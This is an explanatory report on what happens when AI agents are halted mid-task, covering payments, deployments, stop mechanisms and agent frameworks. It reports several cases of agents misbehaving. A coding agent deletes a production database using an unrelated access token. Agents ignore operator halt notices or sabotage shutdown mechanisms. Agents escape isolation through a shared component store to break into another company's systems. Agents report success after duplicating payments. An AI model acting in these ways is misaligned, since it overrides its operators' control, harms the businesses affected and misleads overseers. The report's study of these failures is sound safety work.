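The table assumes that the payment should have been made. If someone halted the agent because the invoice was fraudulent, the company still has to record that the money left its account. It should then ask for a refund, which is the compensating action, and send the supplier a different notice from the usual one. The reason for the halt also determines who does this work. An agent halted for routine maintenance could do it after restarting. If the agent had been behaving strangely, a person or a separate recovery program should do it from the log instead.

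### Asking the bank before sending again

If the agent is halted after sending a payment request but before recording the result, the log contains a request key and no result. If the agent then simply continued from its saved context, the payment would look unfinished, and the agent might send another with a new key. The bank would treat that as a separate payment, and €24,000 would leave the account.

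Sending the request again with the original key avoids the duplicate, provided that the bank executes each key only once. But if the first request never arrived, the resend would pay the supplier after someone had ordered the agent to stop. A query changes nothing, so it should come first. The bank's reply determines what to do:

- **Completed:** record the payment and notify the supplier.
- **Rejected:** no money has moved, so someone can decide afresh whether to pay.
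- **In progress:** wait and ask again.
- **No record:** the request may be lost, or it may still be on its way.

The last reply is difficult because, as Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, checking alone cannot always resolve it. The request may be lost for good, or it may be delayed and take effect later. An agent that always completes the task must eventually resend a lost request. If the delay is long enough, the agent will have seen the same replies in both cases by then, so it will also resend the delayed request and pay twice.

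A known limit on the delay solves the problem. If a request can take effect at most Δ after the agent sends it, and the bank's records lag by at most λ, an answer of "no record" is reliable after:

waiting time = Δ + λ

If Δ is ten minutes and λ is two, the company can trust the answer after twelve minutes. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 episodes. The agents worked with six simulated services, and Li deliberately dropped or delayed some of the services' replies. A program then compared a ledger of what actually happened with what the task required.

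When an action had taken effect but its confirmation was lost, six leading models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent saw only a normal success message and had no reason to check.

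Li also tested deliberate waiting, with four models and delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Method | Required actions done exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' usual behaviour | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Request keys on every action that needs one, attached automatically | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

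Keys prevented duplicates much better than waiting did, but only when agents used them consistently. In 432 cases, agents retried a delayed request with its original key, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

Wang and colleagues point out that a conventional program repeats exactly the same request, whereas a language model rewrites it each time and may change the wording or details. A key calculated from the contents would then change too. The harness should therefore create the key once for each intended payment and attach it to every attempt, whatever the model writes.

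Li's agents kept running after a fault, whereas when an agent is halted, whoever takes over has to work out what it had already done. The percentages measure how agents respond to these faults, not how often real banks produce them. Still, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so an agent's own summary gives whoever takes over poor evidence that it paid only once.

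### Recovery from a plan or from a log

SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, uses a language model to plan recovery in advance. The model plans the task, finds a compensating action for each step and turns the plan into program code. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order, and the model may make a new plan. Perera and colleagues object that the model can choose the wrong compensating action or give it the wrong inputs, and that unforeseen failures can lead to repeated replanning.

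Their own system, Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), logs every tool call as it happens. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error seems temporary, and then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate for the completed calls in reverse order. Developers can specify the compensating actions directly or in the tools' descriptions. Otherwise, RAC gets them from a language model.

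Perera and colleagues ran both systems three times on each test problem. Three of the problems involved failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a stronger model, GPT-5.4.

| Problem | SagaLLM, Gemini | RAC, Gemini | SagaLLM, GPT-5.4 | RAC, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
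| Machines fail permanently | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The flight problem most resembles a halted payment, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. With Gemini, RAC took less than half as long as SagaLLM on this problem but used about twice as much text. Neither system solved it with GPT-5.4. In an additional run without limits, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions on the problem that involved permanent failures, each of which could have been a cancellation or a refund if the tools had been real.

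RAC's lead is plausible but rests on only three runs. The published SagaLLM code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it, so they tested a version they had modified. On another problem, one of their tables shows RAC succeeding in all three runs and another shows only one success. RAC also relied on a language model to find the compensating actions in most of the tests, so they don't cleanly compare a log with a model.

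RAC's design would need changes before it handled payments. It retries after a temporary error, but its published procedure includes no request key for the retry. If the first payment went through but the reply was lost, the company could pay twice. In Li's tests, automatic retries of this kind reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensating action for that tool. This suits a command that prints text, but RAC would also treat a payment with no refund tool as harmless.

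### Holding effects back until the end

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for compensation by delaying the effects of the agent's actions. It makes file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions, such as messages and payments, in an outbox. When the agent has finished, the system checks the whole task and releases or discards everything.

An agent paying the supplier would prepare the payment and the notice without sending either. Halting it at that stage leaves nothing to undo, as long as the stop order also freezes the outbox. The company could discard the prepared work or keep it for review, and either choice would leave this payment in a passive safe state.

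Cordon shortens the period in which a halt is dangerous but does not eliminate it. Some actions cannot wait in an outbox, because the agent needs their results to continue. A reservation of funds does not protect the money until the bank receives it. The payment also has to leave the outbox eventually, and a halt at that moment again leaves it unclear whether the payment went through.

When the system restarts after a crash, it can automatically abort a task that it had prepared if it has no record of any execution. If it has records of only part of the execution, a person has to review the task. The system does not resend an action that has left the outbox unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

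Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an agent would break a rule, for example by putting a secret into an outgoing message. Without protection, the forbidden effect occurred in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected another 5 afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test, Cordon undid five failed tasks in a median of about 4 milliseconds and passed all 15 checks of whether work could resume.

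These results show that holding effects back can work, but the 45 tasks tested rule-breaking rather than halted payments. Chen and colleagues built the tasks themselves, and the rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. The rollback test covered local changes, which are much easier to undo than a payment that has reached another bank.

### When compensation fails or comes too late

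A compensating action can itself fail or have an unknown outcome. For example, a refund request may receive no reply, and a careless retry could refund the money twice. Each refund therefore needs its own request key and log entry. RAC's published procedure compensates for steps in reverse order, stops at the first compensating action that fails, and reports the error. The effects of the earlier steps would then remain until someone dealt with them.

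Even a successful refund may come too late. Suppose the company in the example pays the invoice twice and has €6,000 left. A wage payment of €10,000 fails the next morning, and the supplier returns the extra €12,000 two days later. The refund corrects the account balance, but the staff were not paid on time. Li's scoring reflects this by counting a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunds it.

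A specification should therefore cover what happens when compensation fails. It needs to state who takes over, what records they will have and how soon they must act. It should also state which effects to report to anyone who may have relied on them, such as a supplier that has already shipped goods.

### Restarting work after the Microsoft 365 outage

The same questions arise for many tasks at once when a shared service fails. On 12 November 2026, a software defect disabled many of the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the active disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 the next. Most affected users could not open their mailboxes, and many emails arrived late.

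El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes of the outage. Some AI products connected to Microsoft 365 lost access to email and calendars, but that does not mean any agent repeated an order or a payment.

Customers still had to decide when to resume their own work. According to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the weekend while Microsoft was recovering. It checked and reopened them one at a time, and they were all running by Monday afternoon. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended legal deadlines for the two days of the outage because lawyers could not reliably receive the email codes they needed to file documents.

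The article argues that agents would make this stage riskier. In its hypothetical example, a hospital's agent orders supplies just before the connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the agent never receives the confirmation. A staff member phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a lorry. When the connection returns, the agent's saved state still lists the order as unconfirmed, and retrying it without checking would send a second shipment. Li's simulations make this mechanism credible.

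Email made the uncertainty last unusually long. Microsoft extended how long its system kept trying to deliver messages from 24 to 48 hours, according to El Cronista. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that queued messages then arrived and none were lost. An order sent by email could therefore have arrived long after its sender had given up and placed it again by phone, so waiting an hour before checking would not have been enough.

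Before an agent resumes work that changes anything, the company therefore has to reconcile its records with the outside world:

1. Let the agent read records and prepare drafts, but block payments, orders and messages.
2. List every request in the log that has no result, and query the receiving service about each one.
3. Add what people did by hand during the halt, such as the phone call to the supplier.
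4. Check whether each task is still needed, and whether its approval, price and payment details are still valid.
5. Correct the agent's saved state, then allow it to act again in stages, with the most consequential actions last.

Request keys may expire during a long halt, because services need not store them forever. For example, if a bank deletes keys after 24 hours and the agent sends a payment on Thursday evening, then resends it on Monday with the same key, the bank may treat it as a new payment. After a halt that long, someone has to check the account statement before the agent resends anything.

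The checks also take staff time. If an outage leaves 600 requests in doubt and the staff can check 20 an hour, the work takes 30 hours. If automatic queries settle 95% of the requests, the remaining 30 take the staff an hour and a half. Releasing the agents in groups also protects the recovering service. During the Microsoft outage, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back, and some stopped responding again.

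The hospital may need some supplies that afternoon, before the full reconciliation is finished, so staff should be able to deal with urgent orders first. They can phone the supplier to check whether an order exists, then record the answer in the log before the agent is allowed to order again.

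## An AI agent halted in the middle of a software deployment

Deploying software means installing a new version on the servers that run a service, usually while customers are using it. This changes the programs that handle every record, so an error can affect more records than a duplicate order, which leaves one wrong record. If someone halts an AI agent halfway through a deployment, the service keeps running in whatever condition the agent left it.

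Suppose a web shop runs on ten servers and an agent updates them two at a time. For each pair, it diverts customers' requests to the other eight, installs the new version, tests it and returns the pair to service. If the agent halts after two pairs, four servers run the new version and six run the old one. A customer's successive clicks may then reach different versions, and the new version may save an order in a form that the old one cannot read.

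All ten servers also share a database. Its schema, the list of its tables and columns, may be only partly changed and fit neither the old program nor the new one. Testers normally try the old program with the old schema and the new program with the new schema. Other combinations occur during a rollout, and a halt can prolong one of them from the intended minute to a whole weekend.

Locks can also remain in place after the agent halts. Halting the model may leave the harness's connection to the database open, and while it is open, the database may keep records locked for a change the agent never finished. Many databases can end a transaction that has been idle for a set time, so the specifier should choose that time. The deployment tool may hold its own lock, which prevents anyone else from installing a repair.

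Diverted traffic can go unnoticed the longest. If each server can handle 100 requests a second and the agent halts with two servers out of use, the remaining eight can handle 800. At three in the morning the shop receives 400 requests a second and everything works. At nine it receives 900, and customers start to get errors. Until then the shop is in a maintained safe state, with a coping time of six hours.

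### Knight Capital, August 2012

In the best-known case, people left a software rollout unfinished at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would start on 1 August 2012. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the markets. The router's new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect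 when an order was complete, and had not tested the function since.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the markets because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

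Meanwhile, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the old program, which had been safe as long as no order carried the flag. But flagged orders kept arriving, and they now started Power Peg on those servers as well.

Rolling back is therefore not always the safe choice. An agent told to roll back whenever something goes wrong could have made the same mistake. Before a rollback, someone has to find out what else has changed since the old version last ran, including the schema, the data the new version has written and the requests other systems now send.

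Knight had safer options. It could have taken the eighth server out of service or installed the missing code there, but both required knowing which server was at fault. Disconnecting the router from the markets required no diagnosis. It would have left customers' orders unfilled and Knight holding unwanted shares, but Knight would have stopped accumulating more. The SEC found that Knight's technicians lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

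An automatic trip would have been faster still. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed the limit in about a second. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

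### Making each intermediate state safe

A half-finished rollout is safe if the old and new versions can each handle whatever the other writes or sends for as long as both are in use. At Knight, a new flag would probably have been enough, because it would not have activated Power Peg on the server the technician missed.

Databases need more care because all the servers share one schema. Suppose the web shop wants to rename the column "phone" to "mobile". If the agent renames the column first, every server still running the old program fails. If it installs the new program first, that program fails until the column is renamed. Engineers avoid both failures by adding the new column before they remove the old one. The table shows one way to do this in five steps.

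| Step | Safe state if the agent halts here | Safe direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty "mobile" column, and a rule in the database that copies any change in one column to the other | The old program runs as before and ignores the new column | Either |
| 2. Copy the existing numbers into the new column, in batches | The old program runs as before; the new one must not start yet | Either |
| 3. Install the new program, server by server | Both programs run, and the rule keeps the two columns the same | Either, after returning any diverted servers to work |
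| 4. Remove the copying rule | Only the new program runs, and the old column goes out of date | Forward |
| 5. Delete the old column | Only the new program runs | None needed; the old program no longer works |

The batches in step 2 keep the locks short. With two million customers and 10,000 to a batch, the agent copies 200 batches. If each takes two seconds, the job takes nearly seven minutes. A single large transaction could keep records locked throughout, and a halt near the end would make the database undo everything. With batches, a halt loses at most two seconds of work, as long as the database closes the abandoned transaction.

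After step 4, reinstalling the old program is no longer a safe way to go back, because the shop would show outdated phone numbers without any error message. An engineer would first have to copy the current numbers into the old column and restore the rule. It therefore makes sense to let the agent carry out the first three steps, run the new program for a week, and require a person's approval for the fourth.

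The method's drawback is that removal of the old version comes last, when the new version already works and nobody is in a hurry to finish. Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for nine years after its last use. The specification should set a date for the removal and name someone responsible for it, because the safe intermediate state may become hazardous if it is left in place.

### Small first batches and changes that revert by themselves

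Engineers also limit the damage by updating only a few servers first. If a shop has twenty servers and the agent updates one, a fault in the new version affects about 5% of requests, and a halt at that point leaves most customers on a version already known to work.

The first batch has to run long enough to reveal a fault. If the new version fails on one request in a thousand and the server handles ten requests a second, it will produce about 36 failures in an hour but only three in five minutes, which staff could easily mistake for chance. The batch also has to receive the kind of work that could trigger the fault. Knight installed its code in stages too, but the trading programme only began on 1 August, so the earlier stages did not test the code on the new orders.

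Some changes are risky even on a single machine. An engineer who changes the settings of a remote router can cut off the connection needed to correct a mistake. With a self-reverting change, the router starts a timer, for example ten minutes, when it applies the new settings. If it doesn't receive confirmation before the timer runs out, it restores the old settings.

This suits an AI agent that someone may halt at any moment. If the agent stops before confirming, the router returns to a known state without further instructions. The timer has to run on the router, because a timer in the harness could stop with the agent. The confirmation should depend on a separate check that real traffic is getting through, since the agent might confirm a change that only appears to work.

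The old settings must still be safe when the timer runs out, which is the same limit Knight's staff ran into. In the phone-number example, a timer set in step 3 that ran out after step 4 would restore the old program, which no longer fits the database. The agent should therefore make sure no timer is still running before it begins a step that rules out going back.

### STRATUS and its undo agent

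A timer alone is not enough to undo a longer series of operations. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it and a third carries out a repair. If the repair makes matters worse, an undo agent reverses it. This agent goes through the recorded operations from latest to earliest and restores the state saved before each one, without making any plans of its own.

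To decide whether a repair has helped, the system calculates a severity score:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* determine how much each counts. Before a repair, the system records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

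Chen and colleagues prove that no completed repair can leave the service with a higher score than it had when the failure was detected. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- The undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each repair has a limited number of commands.

The software enforces these as far as it can. It rejects operations it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup area instead of deleting it.

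The researchers tested STRATUS on simulated cloud services from two benchmarks, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On AIOpsLab it repaired 9 of 13 faults, compared with 6 for the best of the other agents. On ITBench it repaired 9 of 18, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of about 9%. The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because in eight of those problems STRATUS relied on the artificial fault disappearing when it restarted the affected component, and the paper warns that this may not work on real faults.

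The success rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but the comparison with and without undo is still useful because the model was the same each time. STRATUS solved two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems when it could try only once. It solved three when it could retry but had to continue from the state the failed attempt had left, and nine when it could undo the failed attempt before each retry. A failed repair usually left the system harder to fix, so restoring the earlier state helped more than extra attempts alone.

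The proof covers the service only before and after a repair, which is its most important limit for anyone who might halt such an agent. In one example from the paper, a repair shuts down every copy of a program, installs a patch and starts three new copies. The severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11. A halt in the middle would leave it at 22, perhaps with no copy running. If the halt also stopped the undo agent, nothing would bring the severity back down.

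The undo agent therefore has to keep running after the halt, and it needs its own access to the recorded states and to the lock that lets only one agent make changes. The limit of 20 commands also needs a time limit, because if each command took 30 seconds, the service could spend ten minutes in states that the proof does not cover.

The assumptions are harder to meet outside a test. Engineers and automatic tools often change a live system at the same time as an agent, and an exact undo could erase their work, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with shared files. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult where a program has its own internal state or interacts with outside systems. Rolling back Knight's servers, for example, could not have reversed the trades they had already made.

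Kang and colleagues object that people can check this kind of rollback only after the operation has run. A designer could use both methods, running Kang and colleagues' POLAR check before each command and keeping an undo agent in case commands need to be reversed.

There is little independent evidence from real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, describes several operations agents that companies already use, but every report on their performance comes from the company that built the agent. Repair benchmarks also don't measure what happens after a halt. *UndoBench* (2026) comes closer by testing whether an agent that can complete a task can also recover when something fails partway through. It includes 36 workflows and 36 faults that occur before, during or after a change to an outside system.

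### When no human can stop the agent in time

Staff at Knight had 45 minutes but no plan, while staff overseeing an AI agent may have a plan and no time to use it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* cites an operations agent called DualLane that carried out its plans in a median of 4.2 seconds. A person who needs a minute to notice a problem and another to decide what to do would usually be too late.

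On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and by Crane's account the deletion took 9 seconds.

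Even someone watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene, because the process safety time was shorter than any human response. Process safety time is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harm if nothing stops it. Once Railway's system had accepted the request, halting the agent would have had no effect.

Railway confirms the main points. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that a deletion through this interface ran immediately and could not be undone, while the same deletion from the website's dashboard had a 48-hour waiting period. Railway has since added the waiting period to the interface. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

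The delay turns an irreversible operation into a staged one and gives people two days to respond instead of nine seconds. As with a reactor mixture, the delay has to outlast the longest period when nobody is watching, so two days may not cover a weekend. The specifier also has to make sure the agent cannot shorten the delay.

Railway eventually recovered the data, but by then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Newer customers were missing from the restored database but still existed in the separate payment service, which kept billing them. As at Knight, returning one part of the system to an earlier state caused problems because the other parts had not gone back with it.

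A stop can also come too late when deletion is the first half of a planned change. In December 2025 a cost-management feature of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working, for 13 hours according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters. The interruption began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tool reportedly had an operator's permissions and could make changes without review.

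Amazon disputes this. In a blog post of February 2026, it attributes a "brief" interruption to user error, specifically a role configured with the wrong access. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

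The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a misconfigured role can allow a deletion without causing it. Amazon's post does not mention a deletion. If the newspaper is right that there was one, halting Kiro after it would have left the feature with no environment, and finishing the job would have been the quickest way to restore the feature. It would be better to create the new environment beside the old one, test it, switch customers over and delete the old one days later. A halt at any point would then leave at least one working environment.

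### When stopping the agent starts something else

Halting an agent can also set off new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Lu advises disabling that task before stopping the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement should take over first.

Deployment systems contain many such arrangements, most of which engineers added for good reasons. The table lists four that could affect the web shop.

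| Before the halt | What the halt sets off | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent regularly renews its lock on the deployment tool | The lock expires, and the next deployment starts on servers with mixed versions | Pause the queue, or pass the lock to a recovery program |
| A supervising program checks that the agent is running | It starts a new copy, which begins the rollout again | Turn off the automatic restart |
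| A standby agent receives a signal from the first one | It takes over and continues the rollout | Put the standby on hold, unless it is the chosen replacement |
| A change is waiting for confirmation | The server restores the old version | Allow this only if the old version still fits the database |

Disabling every arrangement would be a mistake, because the last one listed may be what makes the halt safe. The specifier has to decide for each arrangement whether the activity it starts would help in the state the halt leaves behind. For example, if the agent was halted because of a fault in its model or instructions, a standby agent with the same model and instructions would probably repeat the fault.

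Lu's order of work takes time, which is a problem if the agent is deleting data. Some triggers act only after a delay, though, so staff can disable those after stopping the agent. Suppose the supervising program restarts the agent within one second, while the lock expires two minutes after its last renewal. Staff have to turn off the restart first, but they can pause the queue after stopping the agent, as long as they do it before the lock expires. If the agent last renewed the lock 30 seconds before the halt, they have a minute and a half to pause the queue.

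## Making the stop reach the whole agent, and deciding who may order it

Turning off automatic restart keeps a halted agent from coming back, but the agent may already have started other work that continues without it. In a hypothetical example, a web shop's agent is running a sale. It has asked an email service to send 60,000 messages at 50 a second, scheduled an hourly job that updates prices, and told a second agent to order more stock. Five minutes after the first email goes out, an operator stops the agent's harness. The email service still sends the remaining 45,000 messages, the prices still change on the hour, and the second agent keeps ordering stock.

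### Where a stop can act

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply, and points out that no single halt stops everything. The table adapts his list and adds credentials, scheduled jobs and other agents.

| Where the stop acts | What ends | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | New decisions | Tool calls that the model has already requested | Model provider |
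| Harness | New tool calls | Calls in progress | Company that runs the agent |
| Credentials | New requests that need them | Requests that a service has already accepted | The company, or the service that issued them |
| Network connection | New traffic to other systems | Local work, and jobs running elsewhere | The company or its cloud operator |
| Scheduled jobs | Future runs | The agent, and any run in progress | Whoever operates the scheduler |
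| Other agents | Work that the agent passed on | Jobs and agents that they started themselves | Possibly another company |
| Processors or power | Everything on those machines | Copies elsewhere, and all outside effects | Data centre or electricity company |

Perez warns that cutting the power, though it looks like the most thorough option, may corrupt the logs people need to work out what the agent did. Blocking a single tool can fail because the harness may retry or use another route.

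Revoking credentials works across many tools at once, though not always immediately. Some services accept an access token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. A token that lasts an hour can therefore keep working for almost an hour after the stop. Tokens that last five minutes shorten this delay, but if the service that issues them fails, every agent halts within five minutes, perhaps in the middle of a payment.

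An operator can only stop the jobs and agents that somebody has recorded. The harness should therefore start all of them itself and label each with its run number. An agent with unrestricted command-line access can get round this by scheduling a job directly. Delegation also multiplies the number of agents to stop. If each agent can start three others, three levels of delegation can add 39 agents. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes one commercial framework that limits both the depth of delegation and the number of agents running at once.

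Agents can also coordinate through a channel that nobody listed. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were in a security test meant to isolate them from one another. According to Perez, they communicated through a shared store of software components that they should only have been able to read, and about 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. Only OpenAI could halt the agents themselves, and it did not trace the intrusion to them until four days later.

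To confirm that the stop has worked, staff also need to monitor, for longer than the agent's longest scheduled interval, the services it used. In the web shop, a ten-minute check could miss the hourly price job.

### Asking an agent to stop

Sending the agent a message is the easiest way to stop it, but it works only if the agent cooperates. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents comply. The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes with read-only commands. After the first or second command, they received a notice that the operator had requested a halt. The notice came either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

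GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. Neither model mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but still finished the work, so making the notice more visible was not enough to stop them.

With the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The samples are small and the models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The task may also have made continuing look reasonable, since finishing a read-only health check harms nobody. Still, an operator who relies on a message to stop an agent needs to test the particular model.

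Munirathinam then moved the decision from the model to the harness, which scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the run when it found one. In tests with simulated tools, this stopped all 120 runs across six models. As Munirathinam acknowledges, this result follows from the design, because a model cannot request another tool call once the harness has ended the loop. When the agents decided for themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those.

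This harness looks for the notice only when a tool returns a result, so a ten-minute call can delay the halt by ten minutes. Anyone who can write into a tool's output can also stop the agent. Sending the order through a separate, authenticated channel that the harness checks while tools are running fixes both problems.

Bengio and colleagues likewise recommend putting stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. Munirathinam cites an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

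### What six frameworks do when someone presses pause

Most developers build their harness from a framework, a ready-made package that includes functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint by one independent researcher, tested these functions in six widely used open-source frameworks against four requirements:

- While a person is deciding whether to approve an action, none of the run's controlled actions takes effect.
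- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The tests used small programs with no language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Khan defined what would count as a failure before each test.

| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Repeated action after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a reported timeout |
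|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | No result | Yes, for some tools | No, but it reports the timeout late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

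All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let another action take effect during the pause. This happens when an agent requests two actions in the same step and only one needs approval. For example, an agent might ask to delete a customer's account, which needs approval, and to email the customer that the account is gone, which does not. The framework holds the deletion but sends the email, and rejecting the deletion later does not recall it.

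In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval in the workflow.

Whether a tool can be cancelled often depends on how it runs. Many Python tools run in a separate thread, a strand of work that the framework cannot interrupt. The framework can therefore report that it has cancelled a run before the thread finishes sending a payment. OpenAI's framework avoids one version of this problem because it does not allow a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. CrewAI waits past the deadline for the action to finish, and only then reports the timeout.

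Khan describes these results as mismatches between what the functions' names suggest and what they do, and leaves open whether each is a bug. That is fair, since a developer who required approval only for the deletion may have wanted other work to continue. But the person who clicks "reject" probably doesn't know which actions the developer exempted from approval.

### How often the leak would happen in practice

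Khan also ran four language models on LangGraph, using three tasks chosen because they tended to produce the dangerous combination. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The leak occurred every time a model requested a consequential action and a harmless one together, because the test program put the approval request alongside the consequential action instead of before it. If a developer attached the approval to the consequential tool itself, only the harmless action would normally run during the pause. The figure of 215 therefore measures how often these models made such combined requests in three selected tasks, not how often real payments go through without approval.

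Two consequential actions in the same step are more worrying. On five tasks that each needed two such actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. On a public customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, models mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. However, GPT-4o combined changes in 9 of the 52 batches that included a controlled action.

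Khan found 13 public user reports of related failures, including resumed runs that repeated their work and cancelled runs that kept running. None described an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve another. The flaw exists in the versions tested, but nobody has measured how often it causes harm.

### A gate outside the framework

As a repair, Khan proposes a separate program, called SoundGate, that decides whether each action may go ahead. A tool has to ask the gate before it does anything with an outside effect, and the gate applies its rules in a fixed order:

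1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released the same action, refuse the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A framework may still resume too early or leave a thread running, but the gate then blocks the late action. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, no action took effect during a pause. The gate added about a millisecond to each change. A framework could also prevent the leak by holding every action in a step until the person has decided, though this would slow the agent somewhat.

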